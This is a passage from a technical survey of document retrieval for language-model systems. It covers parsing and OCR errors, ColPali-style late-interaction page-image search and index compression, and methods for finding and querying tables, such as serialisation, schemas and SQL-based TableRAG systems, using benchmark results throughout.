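These numbers are a better guide to the kinds of failure than to their frequency, because the documents are unusually hard by design. For the formatting category, people wrote questions about things like underlined text, so a parser that discards underlining was bound to fail them. Sun and colleagues give the accuracy with perfect text as 100% in one analysis and 89.8% in another, so the size of the drops is uncertain. The pattern held when they tried two other search methods, and splitting the text into chunks differently barely changed the average loss (16.2 points against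 16.7).

### Descriptions written before the question

A description of a figure has to be written before anyone knows the question. The eight bars in Calder's chart allow 28 comparisons between pairs, as well as questions about totals and trends. A VLM might write, "Passenger numbers rose towards the summer, and the southern routes were busier for most of the year." This is accurate and would help the search find page 23, but it leaves out the quarter in which the northern routes were ahead.

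For a chart this simple, extracting the data avoids most of the problem, because a table of eight estimates covers all 28 comparisons. But the estimates have to be precise enough to compare. Suppose the northern routes carried 410,000 passengers in the third quarter and the southern routes 400,000. If each reading can be off by 10,000, the table may put them in the wrong order. Doulcet and colleagues' chart score allows small differences when a value has to be estimated from an axis. This is reasonable for judging single values, but an error that small could still reverse the answer to Calder's question. No table could hold everything a person might ask about a photograph or a wiring diagram, so any description has to leave most of it out.

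The alternative is to keep the image and read it again once the question is known. The description then only has to help the search find the page, and a VLM can process the chart with the question in its prompt. *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes a group of 2026 systems that parse on demand in this way. Some parse only selected pages, and one, DocClaw, changes its choice of parsing tools as results come in.

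AgenticOCR, from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), works between the page search and the model that writes the answer. For each retrieved page, a small VLM decides whether anything on it is relevant to the question. If so, it selects a rectangle, rotates it if necessary, and labels it as text, a table, an equation, an image or a mixed region. The tool then returns an enlarged crop and, except for images, a transcription. For Calder's chart, the answering model would receive a close-up of the bars without the rest of the page. Training penalises the VLM for selecting more than 85% of a page as a mixed region, which would amount to parsing everything again.

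Parsing whole documents seems less reliable than Wang and colleagues suggest. They call it "largely solved" because models score 90 to 95% on a standard benchmark, but PaddleOCR-VL, which scored 92.9 on that benchmark, scored only 78.2 on Sun and colleagues' documents. Wang and colleagues also argue that reading on demand is the next problem. The case for reading on demand doesn't depend on parsing being solved, and if whole-page conversion is unreliable, there is more reason to keep the original image available.

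Re-reading adds model calls to every question, whereas a description is generated only once. It also can't help when the search fails to return the right page. It can also lower accuracy. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5, a 2025 model, answered from pictures of the retrieved pages instead of their text, and average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. The main exception was documents with meaningful formatting, where accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.6%. Newer models may do better, and "Why models misread evidence they have been given" discusses supplying the text and the image together. On the 2025 evidence, a system should send images only for charts and formatted passages, and keep using text for ordinary prose.

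### Choosing a parser and finding its faults

The price of a parser says little about its quality. In Doulcet and colleagues' comparison, prices among specialised parsers varied 30-fold. Three of the ten best set-ups were:

| Set-up | Overall score | Chart score | Cost of a million pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse, cheapest setting | 84.6 | 73.1 | $4,000 |
| LlamaParse, best setting | 90.1 | 92.6 | $28,000 |
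| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 74.1 | $65,000 |

LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaParse, designed the test, so a team would need to check the ranking on its own pages. Given the prices, running the cheap setting on every page and the expensive one only on pages with charts seems a sensible compromise. If 15% of pages have charts, this costs about $8,200 per million pages, plus the cost of finding those pages.

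A builder also has to decide what to keep. Storing the page image and the position of each figure takes few resources compared with parsing everything again, and makes it possible to reread the page later. The index should also keep formatting that changes the meaning, such as strikethrough in contracts, even if it makes the text uglier.

The accuracy figures advertised for parsers are a poor way to detect problems. Many measure edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the output into the correct text. One wrong digit on a long page barely affects it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a parser called Marker had a worse edit distance than another called MinerU, but searches over Marker's output recovered more of the evidence for text questions (75.2% against 67.7%). Invented content can also go unnoticed. Doulcet and colleagues found that Mistral OCR 4.1 had added a table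 of percentages to a page that had none. An older measure gave that output 98.6 out of 100, the same as an output without the invented table.

A team learns more by taking questions the system got wrong and reading the stored text for the correct page. If the evidence is missing or garbled there, conversion is at fault, and a better search or language model will not restore it. If the text looks complete, the team can ask the language model the same question twice, first supplying the stored text and then a hand-corrected version. If only the corrected version produces the right answer, that also points to conversion. If both do, the problem is more likely to be the search.

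Some symptoms of conversion errors show up without any test. Staff may search for a number they can see on the page and find nothing. Answers may give figures without units, or with the wrong year. If the system's answers often describe the source documents as ambiguous or badly drafted, someone should check the originals for crossed-out words.

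## Searching images of pages

A search engine can index a document without first converting it to text. In page-image retrieval, a model embeds a picture of each page, and the search compares the question with those embeddings. The picture includes the bars in Calder's passenger chart, so a parser can't drop them before the page reaches the model. The embeddings may still fail to capture them, depending on the model and how large the index can be.

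### How ColPali scores a page

Most current systems follow the design of *ColPali* (Faysse, Sibille and colleagues, 2024), which builds on PaliGemma, a small vision-language model from Google. ColPali shrinks the page to 448 by 448 pixels and cuts it into 1,024 patches in a 32 by 32 grid. A vision encoder embeds the patches. A language model then processes them together, so that each patch's embedding also reflects the rest of the page, and a final layer reduces each embedding to 128 numbers. The question passes through the same language model and final layer, which produce a 128-number embedding for each token.

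The scoring method is called late interaction, because the model processes the question and the page separately and they meet only in the final score. It comes from ColBERT, a text retriever from 2020. The score is

$$S(q,d)=\sum_{i=1}^{N_q}\;\max_{1\le j\le N_d}\; q_i\cdot d_j$$

where $q_i$ is the embedding of the i-th token of the question, $d_j$ is the embedding of the j-th patch of the page, and $N_q$ and $N_d$ are the numbers of tokens and patches. Each token takes its best match anywhere on the page, and the score adds up those best matches.

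Suppose someone searches the Calder report for "northern quarter", and the two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The chart page has three patches: the legend at (0.96, 0.28), the names of the quarters at (0.28, 0.96), and a heading about routes at (0.6, −0.8). The dot products are:

| Token | Legend | Quarter names | Heading | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "northern" | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
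| "quarter" | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.80 | 0.96 |

The chart page scores 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92. Suppose a letter from the chairman is vaguely about both the north and the year's results, with all three of its patches at (0.6, 0.8). It scores 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the chart page ranks first.

Averaging reverses the order of the two pages. If we keep only the average of each page's patches and the average of the question's tokens, the cosine similarity is 0.85 for the chart page and 0.99 for the letter. The heading pulls the chart page's average away from the question, although the page contains a near-perfect match for each word.

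Faysse and colleagues trained ColPali on 118,695 pairs of questions and pages. For each question, the loss compared the right page with only the highest-scoring wrong page in the batch. This loss is InfoNCE with one negative and a temperature of 1. Using all the wrong pages in the batch gave slightly worse results.

They also built a benchmark, ViDoRe, now known as V1. Four of its ten tasks reuse existing question sets about documents, and a fifth is a new set of French tables with human-written labels. The other five each have 1,000 pages and 100 questions written by Claude 3 Sonnet and filtered by people. ColPali averaged 81.3 on nDCG@5, which is nDCG for the first five results. The best text pipeline, in which Claude 3 Sonnet described the figures, averaged 67.0. On scientific figures, ColPali scored 79.1, compared with 40.1 for the best text pipeline. On a set of French environmental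 reports, the most text-heavy of the ten, it only tied with an ordinary text embedding model using OCR text, at 73.2.

### One embedding per page

Document Screenshot Embedding (DSE), another method from 2024, also feeds a picture of the page to a VLM but compresses the result into a single embedding. VisRAG, from the same year, computes its single embedding as a weighted average of the VLM's outputs. It then passes the retrieved page images to a VLM that writes the answer.

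Searching with a single embedding per page takes much less computation. With a 20-token question and a million pages, an exhaustive late-interaction search computes about 20 billion dot products, while a single-vector search computes a million. Ordinary vector databases can also store and search single embeddings. Late interaction keeps local detail that one embedding may blur, and its patch scores can indicate which part of the page matched (see "Checking that an answer rests on its evidence").

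It's harder to say how much accuracy a single embedding loses. In *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction*, Qiao, Ju and colleagues (2025) retrained ColPali and came close to the published results. They also retrained a version that averages everything into one embedding, which scored 27.1 points lower. With a newer VLM, Qwen2-VL, the gap was 25.2 points. They conclude that late interaction is necessary.

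Their other results point to a much smaller gap. They also tested a DSE model based on Qwen2-VL, which scored 85.5 on ViDoRe V1 with one embedding per page. ColQwen2, the late-interaction model based on the same VLM, scored 88.0. The averaged version scored 62.5, so most of the 25-point gap comes from averaging being a weak way to make a single embedding, not from a limit on what one embedding can hold. The DSE model was trained differently, though, so the 2.5-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of using one embedding either.

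A fairer comparison uses one model that can produce either a single embedding per page or many. *EVIE* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model, jina-embeddings-v4, on four benchmarks. Its average nDCG@10 was 64.7 with one embedding per page and 70.8 with many.

Better training data can also provide a useful gain, similar in size to the six points above. Wang and colleagues used a VLM to check the "wrong" pages in their training set, and it classified 14.4% of them as containing all or part of the answer. When they relabelled the pages with the full answer as correct and ignored those with only part of it, one of their late-interaction models improved from 75.6 to 79.2 without changing the number of embeddings.

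ViDoRe V1 can no longer distinguish the leading models well. WeMM-9B, a single-vector model, scores 91.0 on it, and EVIE-8B, a late-interaction model, scores 92.6. On ViDoRe V2, which has four tasks and includes questions with several relevant pages, the same models score 65.6 and 75.4. A team that looked only at V1 would see little reason to pay for a larger index. (ViDoRe V3, the current version, is covered in "Combining separate text and image searches".)

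Single embeddings are still heavily used despite these scores. Lyu (2026) reports in *WeMM-Embedding* that the WeMM models run at scale in search and recommendation across WeChat, including its video and shopping services. Those services also search for many things besides document pages, and each extra embedding per item requires more storage and computation as the collection grows.

### The size of the index

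ColPali's 1,024 patches of 128 numbers, at two bytes per number, take up

$$1{,}024\times128\times2=262{,}144\ \text{bytes}$$

or about 262 kB per page. A million pages need about 262 GB. One embedding of 1,024 numbers takes 2,048 bytes, or about 2 GB for a million pages, so the late-interaction index is 128 times as large.

For the Calder report, the difference is between 31 MB and a quarter of a megabyte, which is too small to matter. Even 10,000 pages need only 2.6 GB. Storage becomes a constraint for larger archives, especially if the embeddings have to stay in memory for fast search, and some newer models need much more of it. NVIDIA's nemotron-colembed-vl-8b-v2 can produce 2,304 embeddings of 4,096 numbers for one page. A million such pages would need 18.9 TB.

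A much smaller index can score almost as well as a large one. On ViDoRe V1, the NVIDIA model scores 92.3, and EVIE-4.5B scores 92.2 with an index less than a hundredth of the size.

### Making the index smaller

There are four common ways to compress a late-interaction index: use shorter embeddings, merge similar patches, discard patches, or store each number less precisely. These methods can be combined, and their compression ratios multiply.

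Shortening keeps only the first part of each embedding, and it works best if the model is trained for it. Wang and colleagues trained EVIE-4.5B so that the first 64 numbers of each embedding work on their own, as do the first 128, 256 and so on up to 2,048. Shortening from 2,048 numbers to 64 makes the index 32 times smaller and lowers the average over four benchmarks by only 1.3 points, from 79.0 to 77.7. On the one benchmark where they compared the two approaches, shortening lowers the score about twice as much for a model trained only at full length.

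Merging, usually called pooling, replaces the embeddings of several similar patches with their average. Much of a page is white background, and its many nearly identical embeddings add little. Faysse and colleagues merged ColPali's patch embeddings until a third were left, and the model kept 97.8% of its score. The score fell noticeably more on the text-heavy French reports, presumably because fewer of their patches were redundant.

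EVIE merges patches much further, down to 32 embeddings per page. Each patch starts as its own group, and the software repeatedly joins the two most similar groups, giving a little weight to their positions on the page. With 64 numbers per embedding, this merging lowers the average from 77.6 to 73.5, while merging by position alone lowers it to 63.9. Many short embeddings also work better than a few long ones that take up the same storage. 64 embeddings of 64 numbers average 75.6, and 16 embeddings of 256 numbers average 72.6.

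Merging patches after the model has processed the page is much safer than giving the model fewer patches to begin with. When Faysse and colleagues trained a version of ColPali with 512 patches instead of 1,024, its score fell by 24.8 points. A small number of embeddings can still represent a page well if the model is built to produce them. A version based on Idefics2, a VLM with a larger language model and a component that condenses the patches, used only 64 embeddings and scored 4.7 points below ColPali.

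Discarding patches is called pruning. *DocPruner* (2025) presents a method that removes a different amount from each page, ranking patches by how much attention the model gives them when it sums up the page. Like writing descriptions of figures, pruning requires deciding what matters before the question is known. A footnote that looks unimportant may be the only place with the answer. But removing the embeddings of the fixed prompt and other non-image tokens from EVIE's index lowers its score by only 0.1 points.

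Merging retains some information from every patch, so much of the recent work combines it with pruning. *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026) describes pruning a page's embeddings first and then merging the rest. *AdaMerge* (2026) sets a separate stopping point for merging on each page, so a dense table can keep more embeddings than a title page.

Quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. Going from two bytes per number to one halves the size of an index, and keeping only the sign reduces it to a sixteenth of its original size. *NeoMME* (Wu, 2026) combined quantisation with merging to make page embeddings 255 times smaller while keeping over 95% of the nDCG@10 score. That result doesn't show how much of the loss came from each method.

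Here are the results for several versions of the EVIE-4.5B index, with the single-vector WeMM-9B for comparison:

| Embeddings per page × numbers in each | GB per million pages | ViDoRe V1 | ViDoRe V2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVIE, up to 1,024 × 2,048 | 4,194 | 92.5 | 74.9 | 79.0 |
| EVIE, up to 1,024 × 64 | 131 | 92.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 |
| EVIE, 64 × 64 | 8.2 | 90.6 | 70.7 | 75.6 |
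| EVIE, 32 × 64 | 4.1 | 89.3 | 67.8 | 73.5 |
| WeMM-9B, 1 × 4,096 | 8.2 | 91.0 | 65.6 | 71.5 |

EVIE's late-interaction index takes up 8.2 GB, no more than WeMM's single-vector index, and EVIE scores about four points higher on average. Storage is therefore a much weaker argument against late interaction than it was in 2024. The comparison somewhat favors EVIE, because it specializes in document pages, while WeMM also has to handle photographs and video.

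Average scores can also hide large losses on individual questions. In a test on 1,000 pages, Wang and colleagues counted 2,521 questions whose page stayed in the top three after merging to 32 embeddings. For another 49 questions, the page fell from the top three to below tenth place, in one case from third to 37th. A language model given the top five pages would no longer receive the evidence for those 49 questions.

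### OmniEVIE and searching in stages

*OmniEVIE* (Lin, 2026), a November release from Tencent, combines most of these methods. It stores each page, image or video as at most 128 embeddings of 64 numbers, at one byte per number. With some extra data to speed up the search, this comes to 9,472 bytes per item, or about 9.5 GB per million items. Compressing the model's output this way lowers the average score over 190 tasks from 60.7 to 60.1. Those tasks include photographs, video and descriptions of software tools, so the loss on dense pages could be larger.

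The extra data allows OmniEVIE to search in three stages. The first compares the question with one average embedding per item. The second scores the remaining items using only the signs of the numbers in their embeddings, and the third computes the full late-interaction score for the items still left. Searching a million items takes 54 milliseconds on a single processor thread, while scoring every item in full would take about 13 seconds, 236 times as long.

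OmniEVIE is also 11 times faster than comparing the question with every item's single 4,096-number embedding. But large single-vector systems normally use an approximate index that skips most of the collection, so late interaction may not be faster in practice.

Searching in stages can lose relevant pages because the first stage ranks them by averages. In the example above, the chart page had the better late-interaction score but the worse average, so a first stage that kept only one page would have discarded it. Keeping more candidates reduces this risk but slows the search.

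Speed is a minor concern for small collections. In Wang and colleagues' test on 1,000 pages, searching the unmerged index took 0.9 milliseconds and searching the smallest one took 0.16, but embedding the question took about 100. Someone searching only the Calder report has no reason to compress the index.

### Where text search did better

Page images might seem to have an advantage on bad scans, because the system doesn't have to recognise every character before it can search. Most, Winjum and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in OCR Translation?*, expected this and found the opposite. They collected 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy, including reports, memos, slides and handwritten notes, and sorted them into four levels of quality. They then compared ColQwen2 with two text pipelines, which shared a text embedding model but used different OCR. One used Nougat, and the other used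 Llama 3.2, a 90-billion-parameter VLM. The scores are recall@5, here the share of questions whose source document is among the first five results:

| Quality | ColQwen2 | Nougat OCR | Llama 3.2 OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born digital | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Good scan | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Imperfect scan | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Almost illegible | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| All | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

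Llama's text performed much better at every level. Faysse and colleagues had compared ColPali with text from Tesseract, an older OCR engine, so this result is further evidence that weak OCR made page images look better than they were.

The table is less informative about the effect of scan quality, because each quality level contains different documents. Most questions about the born-digital group concerned slides. Without the slides, ColQwen2's recall on that group was 0.28, lower than on the almost illegible scans. The type of document seems to have affected ColQwen2's recall more than the quality of the scan did.

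The questions probably favoured text too. Llama 3.3 generated them, and it accepts only text, so its input must have been a transcription. The questions couldn't have been about the height of a bar in a chart, and on the worst scans they could cover only what the transcription had recovered. The same kind of bias helped keyword search on SQuAD.

On DocVQA, a set of scanned business documents in ViDoRe V1, ColQwen2 won by 0.67 to 0.41. Most et al. attribute this to its training on similar questions and conclude that page-image models generalise poorly. That may be part of the explanation, but when Faysse et al. trained ColPali on an entirely separate dataset, its average on ViDoRe V1 fell by only 2.2 points. The DocVQA results also seem to contain a mistake, since the two text pipelines have identical scores to four decimal places on every measure.

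Most and colleagues give the time for an image search as 1 millisecond in one place and 43 in another, so their timings don't settle which approach is faster. The difference in preparation time is clearer, because OCR took about 6 seconds per document and the image pipeline skipped that step.

Text also did well on the French tables in ViDoRe V1. Two text embedding models scored 90.6 and 93.2 in Qiao and colleagues' tests, compared with 89.3 for ColQwen2 and 93.8 for the single-vector DSE model. Text remained far behind on scientific figures, where ColQwen2 scored 86.0 when it searched page images and 38.2 when it searched their OCR text. Image search kept its lead when that collection grew from 500 to 10,000 pages, which lowered nDCG@5 by 17% for images and 21% for text.

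These results favour good OCR for questions about the wording of reports and memos, and page images when the evidence is in a figure. ColQwen2 dates from 2024, and a newer model might close some of the gap on text-heavy documents.

### Small print

A page image can be too small to read. ColPali scales the 297-millimetre height of an A4 page to 448 pixels, or about 1.5 pixels per millimetre. A digit in 8-point type is about 2 millimetres tall, so it is only three pixels high, too few to tell a 3 from an 8. If Calder's fuel table is in small type, resizing effectively erases the number 41.3 before the model processes the page.

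Newer models accept higher-resolution images. EVIE allows up to 1,024 visual tokens per page, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, for a total of about a million pixels. At that resolution, the same digit would be about 8 pixels tall. NeoMME accepts 4K images, in which the digit would be about 23 pixels tall. Larger images take longer to embed and produce more embeddings to store or merge.

The search may not need the digits, because a heading such as "Operating costs" in larger type could be enough to find page 62. But the model that writes the answer needs them, so the system should keep a sharper copy of each page for that step. A team can check for this problem by shrinking a few pages to the retriever's input size and trying to read them.

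### Evidence spread over several pages

Page-image retrievers usually embed each page separately. If a table continues onto a second page but its column headings, such as "Fuel", are only on the first, the second page is a grid of numbers with nothing to connect it to a question about fuel.

Finding all the relevant pages is also harder when a question has several. Tencent's *EVIE-4.5B* model card reports recall@10, the share of a question's relevant pages that appear in the first ten results, as 96.4% on ViDoRe V1, where each question has one relevant page, and 76.6% on V2, where some have several. V2 is harder in other ways too, so scattered evidence may not explain the whole difference. On V2 the first relevant page is usually at or near the top, which suggests that the search often finds part of the evidence and misses the rest.

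Returning the neighbouring pages along with each result is a simple fix for a table that crosses a page break, but it doesn't help when the evidence is on pages far apart, such as 14 and 62.

### Languages that are rare in training

Faysse and colleagues trained ColPali only on English pairs, partly to see whether it would work in other languages. It did well on French tables, with an nDCG@5 of 83.9, probably because its language model had already learned some French. When they added 1,552 French table examples to the training set, that score rose by 2.6 points and the right page came first 5 percentage points more often.

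Design choices that make no difference in English can hurt retrieval in other languages. ColPali adds five extra tokens to every question, which can pick up matches that the question's own words miss. Removing them did not significantly change the English scores but raised the two French scores by 6.3 and 9.8 points.

French is an easy test because it is one of the best-represented languages on the web. Results are probably worse for languages the underlying VLM has rarely seen, especially those in other scripts, but the French experiments don't measure how much worse. Training on a few thousand examples in the right language may be an easy way to improve them. OCR can also do worse in these languages, so a team should test both methods on its own pages.

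### Exact codes and names

An engineer who searches for part "KX-4471" does not want KX-4417. Keyword search can treat the code as a single rare word. Late interaction splits it into several tokens and matches each one to the most similar content anywhere on the page, so a page about KX-4417 might score almost as well.

Qiao and colleagues' examples make this a reasonable worry. When they traced which patches matched each word of a question, "services" matched a patch containing that word, but "health" and "team" matched the patches just above theirs. "Provide" matched part of another word and a piece of white background. This loose matching works for ordinary questions because the other words make up for an odd match, but a search for a part number has no other words to do so.

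These few examples don't measure how often searches for codes fail. A team whose users search for part numbers, case numbers or surnames can try 50 of them on both kinds of index. Whatever the result, the team should probably keep a keyword index alongside the page images, because the text takes little space and an exact match is easy to check.

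## Finding and querying tables

Text search treats a table as a sequence of words and numbers, so it can easily separate a cell, such as the 41.3 in Calder's fuel table, from the headings and unit that give it meaning.

Long tables are harder to use. Suppose Calder also keeps a spreadsheet of its 2025 sales to travel agents, with 5,000 rows and columns for the date, agent, region, route and amount. Someone asks for total sales in the northern region. The 1,250 northern rows average £2,000 each, so the answer is £2.5 million, but that total doesn't appear in any row or sentence.

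At about 30 tokens per row, an 800-token chunk holds 26 rows. The spreadsheet becomes almost 200 chunks, and only the first has the column headings unless the software copies them into the others. If the system indexes each row separately and returns the best 20, even a perfect search gives the model only 20 of the 1,250 northern rows. Those 20 rows add up to about £40,000, or 1.6% of the right answer. Returning more rows gives the right total only if the search finds all 1,250 and the model adds them correctly.

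A database can do the whole calculation with one line of SQL, the standard language for querying tables:

`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM agent_sales WHERE region = 'North'`

The search then only has to find the right table. Reading the table directly is still simpler for the fuel question, so the best method depends on the table's size and the questions people ask.

### Writing tables out as text

Turning a table into text is called serialisation. A system can serialise the whole table, for example in Markdown, or write each row as a sentence that repeats the headings, such as "cost is Fuel, 2024 is 41.3, unit is £ million".

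Early work on searching tables and text together stored each table row as a separate item. *Open Question Answering over Tables and Text* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2020) introduced OTT-QA, a set of about 45,000 questions about Wikipedia. The researchers split 400,000 tables into 5 million rows and stored each row with its column headings, its page title and the table's highest and lowest values. A system can use those values to answer "Which was the largest?", but questions about totals, such as sales by region, are harder because there are too many possible totals to store in advance. Their best system also grouped rows with related passages before searching. It answered over 27% of questions exactly right, compared with under 10% for their baseline.

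Ji, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *TARGET*, compared several ways of indexing tables. The scores are recall@10, here the share of the correct tables found in the first ten results:

| What the index holds | OTT-QA | FeTaQA | TabFact | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, searched with BM25 | 0.967 | 0.082 | 0.338 | 0.544 | 0.700 |
| Embedded column names | 0.658 | 0.208 | 0.506 | 0.648 | 0.932 |
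| Embedded summary written by a model | 0.820 | 0.436 | 0.469 | 0.621 | 0.940 |
| Embedded column names and 100 rows | 0.963 | 0.741 | 0.824 | 0.657 | 0.961 |
| One embedding per row | 0.951 | 0.711 | 0.848 | 0.665 | not tested |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia tables, mostly of 10 to 50 rows. Spider and BIRD use databases with thousands of rows per table, and answering their questions requires SQL.

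Indexing rows along with the column names improved retrieval a lot on FeTaQA but almost not at all on Spider. Ji and colleagues found that SQL questions, such as Spider's, tend to resemble the column names. "What were total sales by region?" mentions two of Calder's columns, so the column names are enough to find the table. "How much did Halloran Travel sell in May?" mentions an agent that appears only in the cells, so the index must include the rows. Embedding every row separately rarely helped much, and on Spider it took about 6 seconds per question instead of a thousandth of a second.

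Without page titles, BM25's high score on OTT-QA falls to 0.592. OTT-QA's annotators made questions self-contained by adding phrases from those titles, which favours keyword search. FeTaQA's tables have names like "example-10461", and BM25 found only 8% of them. Teams whose spreadsheets have names like "final_v3" can therefore improve retrieval with little effort by adding descriptive titles.

Most of these scores would be lower in a large archive. BIRD has only 75 tables, so ten results cover 13% of the collection, and the OTT-QA test used 789 tables. *Denoising Table-Text Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) reports results on the full OTT-QA collection of more than 410,000 tables. BM25 found the right table in the top ten for 62.1% of those questions, and a trained retriever called OTTeR found it for 80.9%.

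### Keeping the table as a picture

A picture of a table keeps merged headings, alignment and colour, which serialisation often loses. It suits tables that fit on a page and whose layout or colour conveys meaning, such as a timetable with cancelled sailings shaded red. Pictures are impractical for the sales spreadsheet, which would fill 100 pages at 50 rows per page.

Page-image search can find tables, but Chen and colleagues found in their VisR-Bench tests that image-based retrievers did worse on tables than on text or figures. Results also vary with the kind of image. In tests on pictures of tables in *Efficient Table Retrieval and Understanding with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), ColPali did worse than the older CLIP when neither had extra training.

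Once the search has found a table, the system can give it to the model as text, as an image or as both. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025), in *Texts or Images?*, compared these formats on 1,600 questions. These are the percentages that two related 72-billion-parameter models from 2024 answered exactly right:

| Model and format | Small table, lookup | Small table, reasoning | Big table, lookup | Big table, reasoning |
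|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, text | 81.3 | 36.9 | 69.5 | 29.2 |
| VLM, text | 88.1 | 60.7 | 78.9 | 46.8 |
| VLM, image | 87.7 | 67.1 | 75.4 | 46.5 |
| VLM, both | 89.4 | 70.0 | 78.2 | 51.5 |

When the same VLM was tested with each format, images clearly outperformed text only on reasoning about small tables. Zhou and colleagues conclude that images work better than text for the large model, but they compare a VLM given images with a different model given text. Most of the apparent advantage of images therefore came from changing the model. Giving the VLM both formats together was best or nearly best everywhere, but used more tokens.

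The text versions in this test were also clean, whereas converting a scanned table to text may introduce errors (see "Converting documents and figures into text"). "Big" tables were those above 2 million pixels and 288 tokens of text. About ten rows of Calder's sales spreadsheet would reach the token cut-off.

How well a model reads an image of a table depends heavily on its vision encoder. *MERIT* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested two encoders with the same language model on questions about financial tables. Accuracy was 57.8% with a general-purpose encoder and 72.2% with one trained on documents and tables. When given the relevant facts directly, both versions scored about 80%, so the difference came from reading the tables rather than from the calculation.

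Calculation can still be the main problem for other models. In *TableVista*, Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on questions that usually require several steps. Qwen3-VL's 8-billion-parameter model scored 43.8% when it had to answer immediately, while the version that reasons first scored 86.0%. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced, scored 81.7% on tables with complex headings, 68.9% on long tables and 61.3% on questions about several tables. A team that tests table images with reasoning off may mistake arithmetic errors for errors in reading the image.

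### Indexing a schema and a summary

A schema lists a table's columns and the type of data in each. For the sales spreadsheet, the index could hold the five column names, a few example values and a sentence such as "Sales to travel agents in 2025, one row per sale". This entry stays the same size even if the table grows to 5 million rows, and it rarely needs updating when the rows change.

Searching for tables by their column names suits questions about whole columns, such as totals and averages, and questions about which data a company has. It works poorly when the question uses a name that appears only in a cell. Summaries of the tables can help when the column names are vague. In Ji and colleagues' test, summaries roughly doubled recall on FeTaQA compared with column names alone, but did slightly worse on TabFact and Spider. The test embedded the summaries with a different model, so the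 comparison isn't exact.

A schema has no amounts to add up, so a system can't answer the question about northern sales from the schema alone. It has to use the schema to find the table that contains the amounts.

### Finding the table, then querying it

*TableRAG* (Yu, Jian and Chen, 2025) stores every table twice, once as serialised text cut into chunks for searching and once in a database. Each chunk links to its table's schema. When the search returns a chunk of the sales spreadsheet, the system follows the link, and a language model writes SQL that runs on all 5,000 rows. The chunk only has to identify the table, so it doesn't matter that it holds just 26 rows.

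This raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a model released in late 2024, from 35.9% to 44.9% on HeteQA, a set of 304 questions about Wikipedia tables and text. Yu and colleagues built HeteQA from operations that SQL can perform, which favours their method. The gain was smaller on an older set of table questions, from 75.4% to 80.4%.

*OpenTableRAG* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic test, with questions from real users of a financial data platform. It has 578 tables with a median of 150,994 rows, and nearly half of the tables change every day. The index for finding tables contains only table and column names. The system picks 15 tables, tries to answer the question from each one separately, and then uses a language model to choose among the answers. The model can revise its SQL after an error, for up to 12 rounds per table.

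With GPT-6.1 Terra, the results on 140 test questions were:

| Tables the system used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the top-ranked table | 31.7% |
| The top 15, with a model choosing the answer | 78.3% |
| The correct table, supplied by the researchers | 96.9% |

Finding the table was much harder than querying it. The 15 candidate tables included a correct one for only 80.0% of questions, and the full system came close to that limit. Trying 15 tables makes up for poor ranking but could take up to 180 rounds of SQL for one question. Better ranking would avoid many of those rounds.

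A query can return a wrong total even when it uses the right table. If Calder's spreadsheet stores the region as "N", a query for "North" matches no rows. If the spreadsheet contains subtotal rows, the query may count some sales twice. Lin and colleagues reduce the first problem by indexing up to 5,000 of each table's most common values, so that the model can look up how a region is written in the table before querying it. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026) tests this kind of matching, including synonyms, abbreviations and typos. General text-embedding models scored between 0.56 and 0.65 out of 1, and the models built for tables scored at most 0.51.

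SQL works best on tables with clear columns. The 2025 survey *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* cites evidence that querying such tables as databases beats having a language model read them, but warns about inconsistent formats and missing values. Calder's fuel table is short, and its unit is in a line outside the grid, so loading it into a database would add work and could lose the unit. Giving the model the whole table with that line attached makes more sense.

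### Agents that search many tables

Some questions need more than one table. If the sales spreadsheet recorded each sales agent's number but not the region, the system would also need a list of agents and their regions. A question about northern sales doesn't mention agents, so a search that ranks each table separately could easily miss the list. *GRAFT* (2026) looks for sets of tables that can be joined. *Octopus* (2026) lets an AI agent decide how many tables to return, because a fixed number includes irrelevant tables for some questions and omits necessary ones for others.

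Agents already choose tables well from small, tidy databases. The system in *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) averaged 95.8% on F1, a score that penalises both missing and unnecessary tables. Answering questions across messier sources is harder. On the first attempt, the best agent in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) correctly answered 57% of 104 questions spread over four database systems.

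*LakeQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about 40 million files from Wikipedia and US government data, including tables with millions of rows. Answering a question requires 13 documents on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored highest on the full set, at 32.9%. Its searches returned 42.4% of the required documents, but it opened only 13.0% of them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that finding documents is the main bottleneck. GPT-5.2's failures on a smaller set fit this conclusion, because in 87 of 111 it either found none of the required datasets or opened none of those it found. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures fit it less well, since 49 of 90 came after it had analysed at least one required file, though other files may still have been missing. The scores also include some answers that didn't depend on the expected evidence. DeepSeek-R1 opened 0.4% of the required documents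 but answered 16.0% of the questions correctly.

### What a unified retriever would need

A unified retriever would have to keep each value linked to its headings and the rest of its row. *TEmBed-T* (Poostforoushan, Vogel and Binnig, 2026) tests this with altered copies of tables. For a table of chief executives and their companies, one copy reorders the rows and columns but keeps every fact. The other swaps values within a column, so that it lists Elon Musk as running Amazon and Andy Jassy as running Tesla. An embedding that captures the table's structure should place the first copy closer to the original than the second.

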